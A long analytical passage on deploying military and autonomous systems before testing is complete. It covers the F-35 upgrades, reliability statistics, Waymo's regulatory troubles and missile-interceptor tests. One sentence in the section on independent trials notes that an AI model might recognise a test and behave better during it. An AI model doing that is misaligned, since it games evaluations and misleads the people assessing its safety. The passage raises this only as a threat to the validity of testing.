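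Building early has not eliminated retrofits either. Satam (2026) reports in *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* that a Navy depot finished converting its first older F-35Bs to TR-3 in June 2026. Wolfe reports that the Air Force plans to spend $133 million fitting the new radar to 14 existing jets in fiscal 2031, and about $1.6 billion on another 167 later. That is roughly $9.5 million per jet, most of it for the radar itself. Some of these jets may already have the new bulkhead, which would make the work easier.

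Concurrency has also made other repairs necessary. Lockheed must request permission to deliver a jet that does not fully meet the contract, and since 2018 an average of about 40 major requests have applied to each jet. By March 2025 the programme had recorded 830 different major requests, of which 475 remained open, some for 15 years. Officials told GAO that the requests resulted largely from developing and producing the aircraft at the same time. Lockheed had already built many jets before tests and inspections found that some of their parts cracked early, came loose or wore out too soon.

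GAO's figures do not prove that waiting would have been better. Block 4's estimated cost rose from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, but GAO attributes this partly to added capabilities and laboratory upgrades. Some of the delay would have happened under any production plan. GAO's most useful criticism is that the programme kept planning for high production when TR-3 was not ready. It could have bought fewer jets for a while, which would have left fewer to park or repair.

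The programme also had a better option for the radar than either of the two offered in its defence. With a bulkhead that fitted both radars, Lockheed could have built jets ready for the new radar and delivered them with the old one. One of Breaking Defense's sources said the discussion about the bulkhead should have happened years ago. The dual-radar design might have added weight or cost, but the programme is now paying for it anyway.

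The Pentagon still intends to buy quickly. On 22 October 2026 it announced a framework for at least 850 more F-35s for the US military over ten years. The Straits Times reports that the framework calls for 156 jets a year, which must include jets for foreign customers. Lockheed delivered only 110 to all its customers in 2024. The deal depends on approval and funding from Congress (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets*).

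### A simulation of deferral

Dillard and Ford used a computer model to compare single-step and staged development, since nobody can build the same weapon both ways. They modelled the development of Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile that the Army had developed in a single step. The model had 30 requirements, eight technologies and about 200 components. Work passed through five phases, from setting requirements to testing by users. Limited numbers of developers and managers slowed the work, and errors sent some of it back.

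They then split the same work into three roughly equal blocks that partly overlapped in time. This table compares the staged project with a single-step project that meets 91 per cent of its requirements in the end:

| | Single step | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement met | Week 470 | Week 397 |
| Last achievable requirement met | Week 518 | Week 762 |
| Development cost | $719 million | $1,555 million |
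| Requirements met by week 518 | 91% | 18% |

Staging gave users the first block about 17 months earlier because it contained less work, but they waited almost five years longer for the rest, and the project cost more than twice as much. The later blocks were slow because each needed its own start-up, contracts and reviews, and because managers had to coordinate several blocks at once.

In a separate run, Dillard and Ford doubled the number of developers on the single-step project. This brought the finish forward by only 30 weeks and raised the cost by 83 per cent. An army that urgently needs a first version may therefore get it sooner by staging the project than by hiring more developers.

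Dillard and Ford warn that the values are relative and do not predict what a real project would cost. The data came from one missile project, and Dillard, a former manager on it, supplied them. The model also splits the project evenly, whereas a sensible manager would put the mature technologies in the first block and leave the difficult ones until later, which might reduce the penalty. It counts requirements but does not account for how much soldiers value each one. Getting the most important third of the requirements early could be worth a long wait for the rest, if a missile that meets only that third is useful.

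Their case studies help with that last condition. They think deferral suits products that are easy to change, cheap to reproduce and urgently needed, and whose performance can improve gradually. It suits products badly if they have an all-or-nothing key requirement, carry people, or need a lot of maintenance. The F-35 carries a pilot and needs a great deal of maintenance. The trouble with TR-3 suggests that even software, which should be the easiest part of the plane to defer, is much less flexible once it has to run a particular radar, display and processor.

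The Army Tactical Missile System was a better candidate for staged fielding. According to Dillard and Ford, it started with mature technologies, arrived on budget and on time, and later came in several versions. Even so, a production change caused a missile failure and an expensive refit of missiles the Army had already bought.

### Buying the uncertain part separately

The US Air Force has tried a different arrangement for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly alongside its fighters. The airframe is fairly conventional, but the autonomy software that carries out the mission is uncertain. General Atomics and Anduril built the first two designs, which both flew in 2025. The Air Force hired other companies, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, to supply the mission software, and it wrote a common interface standard that it controls. As of early 2026, it was installing this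 software on the prototypes and planned to decide on production by the end of September.

Separate contracts let the Air Force try another company's software on the same aircraft, or fly with simpler software for a while, if the first company's is late or performs badly. It can keep testing the airframe in the meantime. The Air Force had no such fallback with the F-35's radar. Software adds no weight and needs no bulkhead, so replacing it should be much easier than replacing a radar.

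But the software still needs enough computing power and suitable sensors, and those need electricity and cooling. If the Air Force buys hundreds of aircraft before it knows what the software requires, it could find that their computers aren't powerful enough, even if the interface is right. Separate contracts also make blame harder to assign. When an aircraft turns the wrong way, the company that built it and the company that wrote the software can blame each other, and the Air Force needs its own engineers to work out which is at fault.

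## How much test evidence a release needs

The readiness scale measures where a part has worked, but not how often. An army with a finished sensor must still decide how many successful trials to require before crews may rely on it. If every trial ends in a clear success or failure, a short formula gives the number. That number is manageable for common failures but impractically large for rare disasters, so regulators of aircraft, reactors and driverless cars also look for other evidence.

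### Counting trials

Suppose the army wants the scout vehicle's sensor to find its target on at least 90 per cent of attempts. Call this required reliability R. If the attempts don't affect one another, a sensor with reliability R succeeds n times in a row with probability Rⁿ. The army wants few inadequate sensors to pass by luck, so it sets a confidence level, C, and runs enough trials to bring Rⁿ down to 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives the number of trials it needs without a failure:

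n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To show 90 per cent reliability at 90 per cent confidence, the army needs 22 trials with no failures. For 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, it needs 299. Twenty-two trials are easy to arrange for a sensor but not for a missile interceptor, because each flight test uses up an interceptor and a target.

Ninety per cent confidence means that a sensor with a reliability of 90 per cent or less would pass the trials at most 10 per cent of the time. The chance that this particular sensor is good may not be 90 per cent, and to work it out the army also needs to know how likely the sensor was to be good before the trials.

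The test also rejects many good sensors. One that works 95 per cent of the time gets through 22 trials without a failure only about a third of the time. The army can allow one failure, but then it needs 38 trials. The chance of at most one failure is Rⁿ + n(1 − R)Rⁿ⁻¹, which first falls below 10 per cent at n = 38 when R is 0.9. Under this rule, the 95 per cent sensor passes 43 per cent of the time.

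The army has to choose its pass rule before testing starts. If it plans 22 trials, sees one failure and then extends the series to 38, a sensor with 90 per cent reliability has a 14 per cent chance of passing instead of 10. A programme office that is already late will be tempted to extend the series.

### Rare harms

The required number of trials grows roughly in proportion to the rarity of the failure. A safety system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station had a target of no more than one failure in 10,000 demands. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, estimate that 99 per cent confidence in that target requires between 10,000 and 100,000 trials. The formula gives about 46,000. Engineers can run that many on a sufficiently realistic simulator.

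Road deaths are much rarer, at about one for every 100 million miles that Americans drive. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calculated in 2016 that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no deadlier than the average driver (cited in Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022, *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*). The calculation uses the same formula, with each mile as a trial and a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

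Aviation rules are stricter still, limiting the probability of a catastrophic failure to one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure. According to Bishop and colleagues, Western regulators accept evidence that the developer followed good practice in writing and checking software, rather than requiring this demonstration for software faults. Britain's nuclear regulator asks for both good practice and independent checks, including statistical testing.

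Driverless cars fit neither approach well. They rely on machine learning, which undermines the established methods for checking software against its requirements, so evidence from driving matters more. But no company can drive 275 million miles before it releases the car.

### What a clean record allows next

Limited release provides trials that a test range can't. Solving the formula for the failure rate shows how much evidence those trials provide. If a system has completed n uses without a failure, the highest failure rate p compatible with that record at 95 per cent confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 uses without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as three in a thousand.

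If the next stage is another 1,000 uses, that rate would produce three failures on average, with a 95 per cent chance of at least one. The same is true after a million clean uses if the next stage is another million, because the bound on the rate falls only as fast as the stages grow. A developer that doubles its total use at every stage therefore never gets a better guarantee about the next one. If it limits each stage to a tenth of all earlier use, the bound allows an average of only 0.3 failures per stage, but doubling the total then takes eight stages.

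A record of 1,000 uses without a failure can't rule out a failure rate as high as three in 1,000, though most systems with that record probably fail less often. Any estimate of how much less often depends on what the engineers already knew about the system.

### What prior evidence adds

In Bayesian inference, an assessor starts with a probability that the system is good and updates it as results arrive. Normally the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. Bishop and colleagues use a conservative version in which the assessor specifies much less. For example, the assessor might say only that there is a 90 per cent chance that the system has no dangerous design fault. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption about everything else.

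Suppose the next stage is again as large as all earlier use. Let x be the chance that a faulty system would have survived so far. It has the same chance of surviving the next stage. The chance of a clean record up to now is 0.9 + 0.1x, since a sound system always survives and a faulty one sometimes does. The chance of a clean record followed by at least one failure is 0.1x(1 − x). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance of a failure in the next stage, given the clean record:

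0.1x(1 − x) / (0.9 + 0.1x)

Nobody knows x, so the assessor takes the value that gives the worst result. That value lies between 0 and 1, because a fault with x close to 0 would almost certainly have appeared already, and one with x close to 1 is so rare that it will probably stay hidden in the next stage too. Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 18x − 9 = 0, so x is about 0.487, and the chance of any failure is about 2.6 per cent. Allowing for several possible failure rates can't make this worse, because the chance of failure would then be a weighted average of the chances for each rate.

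The paper's own figures agree. Its table gives the prior confidence that an assessor needs in order to expect no failure in the next stage:

| Next stage, compared with all earlier use | Prior needed for 95% confidence | Prior needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 82% | 96% |
| Five times | 92% | 98% |
| Ten times | 93% | 99% |
| A hundred times | 95% | 99% |

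For a stage of equal size, the formula gives worst-case failure chances of 5.0 and 1.0 per cent for priors of 82 and 96 per cent, as expected. A faulty system survives a stage five times as large with probability x⁵, so 1 − x⁵ replaces 1 − x in the formula. With a 90 per cent prior, the worst-case failure chance is then 6 per cent, which matches the paper's 94 per cent chance of no mishap.

The bottom row shows that a clean record adds very little when the next stage is a hundred times larger than everything before it. The assessor needs almost as much confidence at the start as at the end. For a small step, the assessor can start from even odds.

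The same clean record can allow three expected failures on one calculation and a 2.6 per cent chance of any failure on the other because of the prior. The worst case rises to 17 per cent if the assessor's prior drops from 90 to 50 per cent, and it approaches certainty as the prior approaches zero. The prior is the weakest part of the method, since engineers have been badly wrong about carefully developed systems. Bishop and colleagues mention the early Space Shuttle software, which had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system, which was certain to destroy the rocket. They treat how much confidence good development justifies as a separate problem.

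Prior evidence can also reduce RAND's figure. If an assessor is already 90 per cent confident that a car is a hundred times safer than the target, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95 per cent confidence that it meets the target. The odds that the car meets the target start at 9 to 1 and have to reach 19 to 1, so the miles only need to roughly double them. But few people would accept that starting belief about a new car.

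A growing fleet also uses up its safety margin faster than a fleet of fixed size. In one of the paper's examples, a company runs five vehicles in a restricted place such as a mine for two years, then adds ten a month. With a prior of 92 per cent, the trial supports 95 per cent confidence over five times as much use. The original five vehicles would take another ten years to reach that amount of use, but the growing fleet reaches it in about ten months. If the company adds only three vehicles a month for the first year, the margin never falls below about 15 months. An army that receives its scout vehicles in batches could plan deliveries in the same way.

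### Where the assumptions fail

Bishop and colleagues think their model suits a mine truck or a factory crane better than a car on public roads. A car's software is too complex for anyone to believe it has no dangerous faults, so an assessor can claim only that the failure rate is very low. The model works until the first accident, which removes all confidence, and any car that drives far enough will eventually have one. The trial formula and the 3/n bound don't require a belief in perfection, but they share the model's other assumptions.

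Test evidence applies to the version tested, so strictly speaking a software update starts the count again. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, work out when an older version's record can still count. The old record helps if the new version is very probably no worse, however safe the old one was. Adding an independent emergency brake to an otherwise unchanged car might qualify, because the new car should fail only in situations where the old one did. If experience suggests that one such change in a hundred makes a car less safe, a long record with the old version can raise confidence in the new one to about 99 per cent, but no further until the new version has its own record. Under a looser assumption, that new versions are usually safer than old ones, a very long clean record with the old version can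 reduce confidence in its replacement, because an excellent old version is harder to match.

Conditions of use also have to match the test conditions. A summer of driving without incident is poor evidence of how a car will handle ice, and a single test car can't cover every region where a fleet will work. Armies have the same problem when they test equipment in one climate and fight in another.

Test results include only the failures that someone notices. If a scout vehicle's sensor misses a tank during a trial and nobody knows the tank was there, the trial counts as a success. Near misses are especially easy to overlook because they leave no damage to report.

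Finally, trials have to be independent. Twenty-two attempts on the same afternoon against the same parked truck are closer to one trial than to 22. In Salako and Zhao's most extreme case, the first result determines all the others, so a system that fails more than once in 10,000 demands can have almost a 99.99 per cent chance of passing any number of tests.

They also consider an assessor who sees a 5 per cent chance that results cluster in this way. As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's worst-case confidence rises, reaches a peak and then falls towards zero. It falls because even a very good system should fail eventually, so a very long run of successes begins to suggest that the tests are too easy or that nobody is detecting the failures. An AI model that recognises a test and behaves better during it could also produce such a run. The decline occurs partly because the assessor rules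 out a perfect system. Preliminary results suggest that the decline matters much less if the assessor allows some chance of one.

### Driverless taxis in California

California approves driverless cars in steps. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment, which means offering the cars for public use. The state's Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service.

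In October 2023, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing but let the company, a subsidiary of General Motors, continue testing with safety drivers. A human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. The DMV said the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise disputed this at the time, but later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. A low accident count is of little use to a regulator that relies on a company's own records and has reason to doubt them.

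Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, has gone much further. It operates in 15 American cities, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). It had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025 (CleanTechnica, *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2025). Waymo (2026) put the total at over 220 million by the end of March 2026, and now puts it at 271.3 million through June.

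Waymo therefore drove farther in those nine months than in all the years before. Under the 3/n bound, a type of accident it had never had by September 2025 could still have been common enough to happen three or four times by the following June.

For more frequent accidents, the evidence is strong. This is Waymo's comparison with average human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
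|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

The first row implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, a difference far too large to be luck. If the comparison is right, the staged release has already prevented many serious injuries that would have happened if the company had waited for RAND's 275 million miles before carrying passengers.

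Waymo's total is now close to 275 million miles, but this does not satisfy RAND's test. The test requires no deaths, and Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths with serious injuries. Waymo has also changed its software and added cities, so the miles were not all driven by the same system under the same conditions.

Waymo made the comparison itself, though it used public crash reports and methods from peer-reviewed papers. It adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day. It compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so the results don't show that the cars are safer than a sober and attentive driver. The cities also get little snow. Waymo corrects the human rate for unreported minor injuries but not for unreported serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes its cars look slightly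 worse on those measures.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers (Benzinga, *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities*, 2026). But in Austin, Waymo's crash rate was higher than the human rate, so a good average across cities does not guarantee a good result in each one.

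Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its most serious regulatory trouble began. Waymo started carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In spring 2026, some of its cars drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones. The company paused freeway rides in May and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. It resumed freeway driving in July and expanded its California service area in August.

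On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic in San Francisco, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that these incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and fixes Waymo made after similar incidents in May.

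The California DMV withdrew one capability, driverless freeway service, without grounding Waymo's fleet. The taxis still use ordinary streets in the state. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction covers both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit. Waymo can still test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. It also stopped driverless freeway service in its other markets.

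Waymo says its cars hit nothing and nobody was hurt in the construction zones on Route 101. A count of crashes would therefore have missed these failures. The DMV acted on the risk to the workers, which seems right, since waiting for a collision would have meant keeping them in danger to gather more evidence.

The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes two more recalls that Waymo filed on 19 November. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a remedy. The other covers junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and Waymo had completed that update on 6 November. A recall here usually means a software update. Waymo can send one to its whole fleet much faster than an army can reopen 400 hulls, but the update can spread a new fault just as quickly.

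Updates do not always work, either. Late in 2025, Waymo changed its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses. A year later, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, since most of the known incidents came after it, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo has probably driven more miles since the fix than before it, so the rate of incidents per mile may have fallen. But some cars still passed stopped buses after the fix, which was meant to prevent that.

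Total harm can also rise while the cars improve. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, although its own analysis found that the crash rate per mile fell. A regulator who wants to limit injuries has to watch fleet size as well as the crash rate.

The DMV says it will reconsider once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Most freeway miles contain neither, so it would be better to count encounters with closed lanes than miles driven. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars handle at least 99.9 per cent of closures correctly, Waymo would need 2,995 encounters without a mistake, all with the same software. It could stage many of them on a closed track or in simulation, but the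 DMV would then have to judge whether staged closures are as confusing as real ones.

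## Deploying missile interceptors before their tests were complete

Each intercept test by the US Missile Defense Agency costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Shielded from Oversight* (2016), a critical history by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. The agency therefore cannot test its interceptors thousands of times, as Waymo can rehearse lane closures on a private track. Its Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD), which is meant to protect the United States from a small attack by long-range missiles, nevertheless went into service in 2004. The unproven part of GMD was the weapon itself, whereas the F-35 programme delivered jets without a radar.

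Satellites and radars track the attacking missile, and an interceptor launches from a silo at Fort Greely in Alaska or Vandenberg in California. Its booster rocket carries a kill vehicle above the atmosphere and releases it. The kill vehicle is a small craft that finds the warhead with an infrared sensor and steers into it with thrusters. GAO's July 2020 report *Missile Defense* explains that the force of the collision alone must destroy the warhead.

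The kill vehicle was the most doubtful part because a near miss would not destroy the warhead. It also had to make the final choice of target, because the radars then available could do only rudimentary sorting of warheads from decoys, according to an earlier report with the same title, GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004). Boosters and radars failed in tests too, but engineers had been building both for decades.

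### The order of December 2002

By August 2000 the interceptor system had missed in two of its three attempts. That month the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, concluded that the results justified further development but not deployment. A month later President Clinton left it to his successor to decide whether to deploy the system.

In January 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, George W. Bush's defence secretary, turned missile defence into a research and development effort with its own oversight rules. The armed services would no longer write formal requirements for it. The law requires an operational test before full-rate production, but the Missile Defense Agency could field interceptors without ever formally deciding on full-rate production. GAO reports that the agency planned no operational test before the first interceptors went on duty. According to Pagliano and O'Rourke, critics complained that budget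 documents did not fully explain what each stage cost or had achieved.

On 11 December 2002, a kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster in a test. Five days later, President Bush issued *National Security Presidential Directive/NSPD-23* (White House, 2002), and the Pentagon began preparing to field a first version of the missile defense system by September 2004. In *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative* (2002), Bush called the first capabilities modest and a starting point for better ones. A Pentagon statement reprinted by the Acronym Institute said the system would have no final or fixed design.

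According to the Arms Control Association, Rumsfeld argued that a limited defence was better than none, though he said he "wouldn't want to oversell it". A year earlier he had said a perfect defence was neither realistic nor necessary. Ronald Kadish, the general in charge of the agency, said that the basic technology worked and that nothing remained to be invented. By then prototypes had hit their targets in five of eight attempts.

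Officials also presented the new sites as a test bed, and this argument had some merit. Until then, every target had come from Vandenberg and every interceptor from Kwajalein, an atoll in the Pacific, so the two always met in the same region and at fairly low speeds. The test bed added a launch site for interceptors in California, another for targets in Alaska, a better radar and five new intercept regions. But the agency planned to put six of the first ten interceptors at Fort Greely, where safety rules prevent test launches, so those six would serve only to defend the country.

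The agency cut the number of intercept tests planned through fiscal 2005 from 19 to 12, eight of which it had already flown. It attempted none in the two years after the failure of December 2002. In February 2004, GAO warned that no component of the planned system had flown in the form the agency would deploy. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors failed to launch. Between those two failures, the government declared the system ready with eight interceptors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Missile Defense*.

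Early fielding also raised costs. GAO found in 2006 that the agency had deployed equipment faster than first planned, but had delivered less of it and exceeded its $6.7 billion cost goal by about $1 billion. Most of the increase went to maintaining equipment already in the field.

### Three versions of the kill vehicle

The agency has deployed three versions: CE-I, CE-II and CE-II Block I. The table shows when each was first deployed and when it first succeeded in an intercept test, using GAO's count of successes.

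| Version | In service | First successful intercept |
|---|---|---|
| CE-I | End of 2004 | September 2007 |
| CE-II | Before deliveries stopped after a failure in December 2010 | June 2014 |
| CE-II Block I | Deliveries due from fiscal 2017 | May 2017 |

The first date is open to dispute. In September 2006 a CE-I kill vehicle struck its target, and the Missile Defense Agency's *Ballistic Missile Defense Intercept Flight Test Record* (2021) lists the test as a hit. DOT&E later judged that the impact was a glancing blow that would not have destroyed the warhead. GAO leaves the test out because the agency planned it to collect data, not to intercept the target.

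CE-II first flew in January 2010. A worker had left out a lockwire during manufacture, so a thruster failed and the kill vehicle missed. Unburned fuel from the target's rocket also interfered with the main radar, which shut down. In the second test, that December, vibration from the thrusters disrupted a new guidance component. Unlike the missing lockwire, this was a design fault, so it could affect every CE-II already in a silo.

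After the second failure, the agency suspended deliveries, SpaceNews reported. It tested a correction in January 2013 on a flight without a target, and CE-II first hit a target in June 2014. GAO puts the cost of correcting the interceptors already in the field at $186 million. That is no more than the cost of a single intercept test, so the repair cost alone is a weak argument against building early. The delay mattered more, because for three and a half years part of the national defence relied on a kill vehicle that had failed both its tests.

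The older version, the CE-I, was no longer a safe fallback either. In July 2013 the agency tested one with about two dozen improvements, and the kill vehicle never separated from its booster. The agency blamed a leaking battery, but another Pentagon test office doubted this because the fault did not recur on the ground. For the next 11 months, each deployed version had failed its latest intercept test. By July 2014 the United States had 30 interceptors in place, according to GAO's *Missile Defense* (2014). A year later GAO criticised the agency for putting production of new interceptors ahead of repairs to deployed ones.

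The agency then began producing Block I before its first intercept test, and GAO objected again, as Space.com's *GAO: Missile Defense Agency Is Using 'High Risk' Approach for Additional Interceptors* reported in 2016. This time the interceptor hit its target in both of its tests, in 2017 and 2019.

### What the flight tests can establish

GAO counts five successes in eight intercept tests of production interceptors between 2007 and 2019. The Missile Defense Agency claims 12 successes in 19 attempts since 1999, including prototypes, but its list contains 11 successful tests and eight failures. Counting both interceptors fired in 2019 and leaving out the failed launch of December 2004, which was meant only to collect data, would give 12 out of 19. These totals end in August 2021.

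Five successes in eight tests is very little evidence. The eight interceptors were of three different versions, but even if they had been identical and had flown under the same conditions, the result would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 25 to 91 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Block I passed both its tests, but a kill vehicle that worked only 22 per cent of the time would still have a 5 per cent chance of doing that.

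In a real attack the military would fire several interceptors at each missile. If each had a 62.5 per cent chance of a hit and their failures were unrelated, four of them would all miss only 2 per cent of the time. But interceptors of the same version can share a fault. Four CE-IIs with the vibration problem might well have all missed, and a good decoy could fool all four. At four per target, the 44 interceptors that GAO counted in 2020 would also be enough for only 11 targets.

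The tests have also been easier than an attack would be. In 2004 GAO reported that the agency was not considering any unrehearsed intercept tests. Early targets carried a transponder that revealed their position, because the test range had no other way to track them accurately enough. In the first intercept test, in 1999, the kill vehicle did not detect the warhead at first and used a large decoy balloon nearby to find it. DOT&E was unsure whether it could have hit the warhead without the balloon.

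Later tests were more realistic. In March 2019 the agency fired two interceptors at a long-range target with countermeasures. The first destroyed the target, and the second hit one of the remaining objects, as planned. But this was the first such salvo, and it came 13 years late, according to The National Interest's *Why Did the U.S. Military Delay a Key Missile-Defense Test*. As of 2020 the agency had still not shown that the system could stop several missiles at once or intercept one at night. Its only night launch was the failed test of December 2002.

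DOT&E nevertheless judged in its report for fiscal 2015 that GMD could defend the country against a limited attack from North Korea or Iran. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO: Missile Shield Still Has Much to Prove*, GAO replied, in effect, that the flight tests were insufficient to demonstrate this. If so, DOT&E could still have been right, but its conclusion must have relied heavily on simulation and expert judgement. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that a simulation cannot reveal a kind of failure that nobody has thought to include, such as the vibration in 2010. The group thinks that measuring the system's reliability would take dozens of flights, which it accepts the country cannot afford.

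### Whether some defence was better than none

Rumsfeld's argument is stronger than the test record might suggest, because an interceptor that misses leaves a city no worse off than having no interceptor. A scout vehicle's crew, by contrast, can die because they trusted a faulty sensor. It was therefore reasonable to field GMD on weaker evidence than a vehicle or an aircraft would need, provided that leaders knew how little its tests had shown.

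The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Global Missile Defense Race* quotes a senior officer on the Joint Chiefs of Staff who had "100 percent confidence" in American defences against North Korea. Eight tests cannot justify that figure, however they are interpreted. A president who believed it might take risks in a crisis that he would otherwise avoid, so an unreliable defence could leave the country worse off than having no defence.

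The argument also fits the first deployment better than later ones. In 2004 the alternative to deploying CE-I was having no interceptors in the silos. By 2010 CE-I was in service, so the agency could have held CE-II back until it had intercepted a target, without leaving the country undefended. CE-I also had problems, but its two most recent intercept tests had succeeded.

Critics are right that the agency repeatedly built interceptors before testing them, and that it put a faulty design into service as a result. The tests do not show that waiting would have been wiser overall, because that depends on how likely an attack seemed in 2002, which is a question for intelligence agencies. No country has since fired a long-range missile at the United States, so the early deployment turned out to be unnecessary, but nobody could have known this at the time.

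In *Ballistic Missile Defense Testing* (2022), the Missile Defense Agency argues that its tests make missiles less valuable to potential adversaries. Intercept tests cannot settle this claim about deterrence either, because it depends on what foreign leaders believe. Even a mediocre system could deter an attacker, who cannot know which interceptors will fail. But foreign leaders can also read about the failures, which could weaken the deterrent.

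The evidence gives little support to the claim that early deployment taught the agency a great deal. Flight tests revealed the best-documented faults, and the agency could have run those tests without putting interceptors on duty. Deployment also made testing harder. GAO found in 2020 that few spare interceptors were left for tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Kinetic Energy Kill for Ballistic Missile Defense* found no conclusive evidence of a learning curve over more than two decades of tests. Production interceptors have succeeded five times in eight, the same rate as the prototypes before Bush's order. But the later tests were harder, and the last three in GAO's count all succeeded, so there has probably been some progress.

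### Two attempts at a replacement

The agency tried to replace all these versions with a Redesigned Kill Vehicle, which would reuse parts from a Navy interceptor to save money. In 2010, outside experts had warned the Navy interceptor's contractor about the performance of such parts. In 2015, the agency waived the requirements that would have forced a redesign, because changing the design so late would have been slow and expensive. In 2017, a member of a review panel warned that the schedule left too little time to fix any problems.

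That panel member became the Pentagon's head of research and engineering in 2018 and cancelled the project the following year. By then it had cost $1.21 billion. The estimated cost of development and first production had risen from $0.87 billion to $2.91 billion, and tests of the parts had shown that the design needed major changes. GAO reports that the agency had once again planned to start production before an intercept test.

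The agency first proposed to begin producing the next attempt, the Next Generation Interceptor, after one successful flight without a target. After talking to DOT&E's staff, it agreed to wait for two successful intercepts. But GAO's *Missile Defense* (June 2024) reported that the programme would overlap design and production so that flight tests could start sooner. GAO also objected that the agency would base important decisions on simulations that did not fully represent how the military would use the interceptor. The Pentagon rejected this criticism at first, but later took steps that satisfied GAO.

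The agency had planned to keep two companies competing at least until the preliminary design review. It instead chose Lockheed Martin in April 2024 (Judson, 2024, *Lockheed chosen to build new homeland missile defense interceptor*). The agency's director has since told senators that the early choice caused delays, according to Defense Daily's *MDA Director Says NGI On Track To Close Design Phase This Year*. *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that trouble with the rocket motors delayed the program by 18 months. The two delays may overlap.

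The Pentagon wanted the first of these interceptors in the field by 2028. After a successful motor test in August, Lockheed Martin (2026) gave the date as 2030, and the final design review is due by the end of this year. The existing interceptors are approaching the end of their planned service life, so the agency may again have to decide whether to fill its silos before testing is complete.

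## Relying on an ally's development and test records

An army that can't afford enough trials of its own can sometimes use the results of an ally's. If the scout vehicle's sensor keeps failing in rain, and an allied army has used a different sensor for six years, buying that one could avoid a long development. But the ally tested it on another vehicle, perhaps in a drier country, and accepted a level of risk to its crews that the buying army might not.

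### What an ally can provide

| Evidence | What it can show | What the buyer must check |
|---|---|---|
| Design data, such as drawings, calculations and software source code | Why the equipment should work, and which faults its designers looked for | The data describe the version on sale, and the buyer's engineers may read them and can analyse them to their own standard |
| Test results | How the equipment performed in stated conditions | The tested item had the same parts and software, the conditions match the buyer's, and the records include failed and abandoned trials |
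| Service history | How often the equipment has failed in real use | The ally used and maintained it in a similar way, and its crews reported the failures |
| A certificate | An authority judged the equipment acceptable | The authority's standard, the use it had in mind, and any restrictions it attached |

Two honest authorities can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. One may accept a dangerous failure every 100,000 hours, while the other accepts no more than one every million hours. A buyer who sees only the first authority's certificate can't tell whether the equipment meets the stricter limit.

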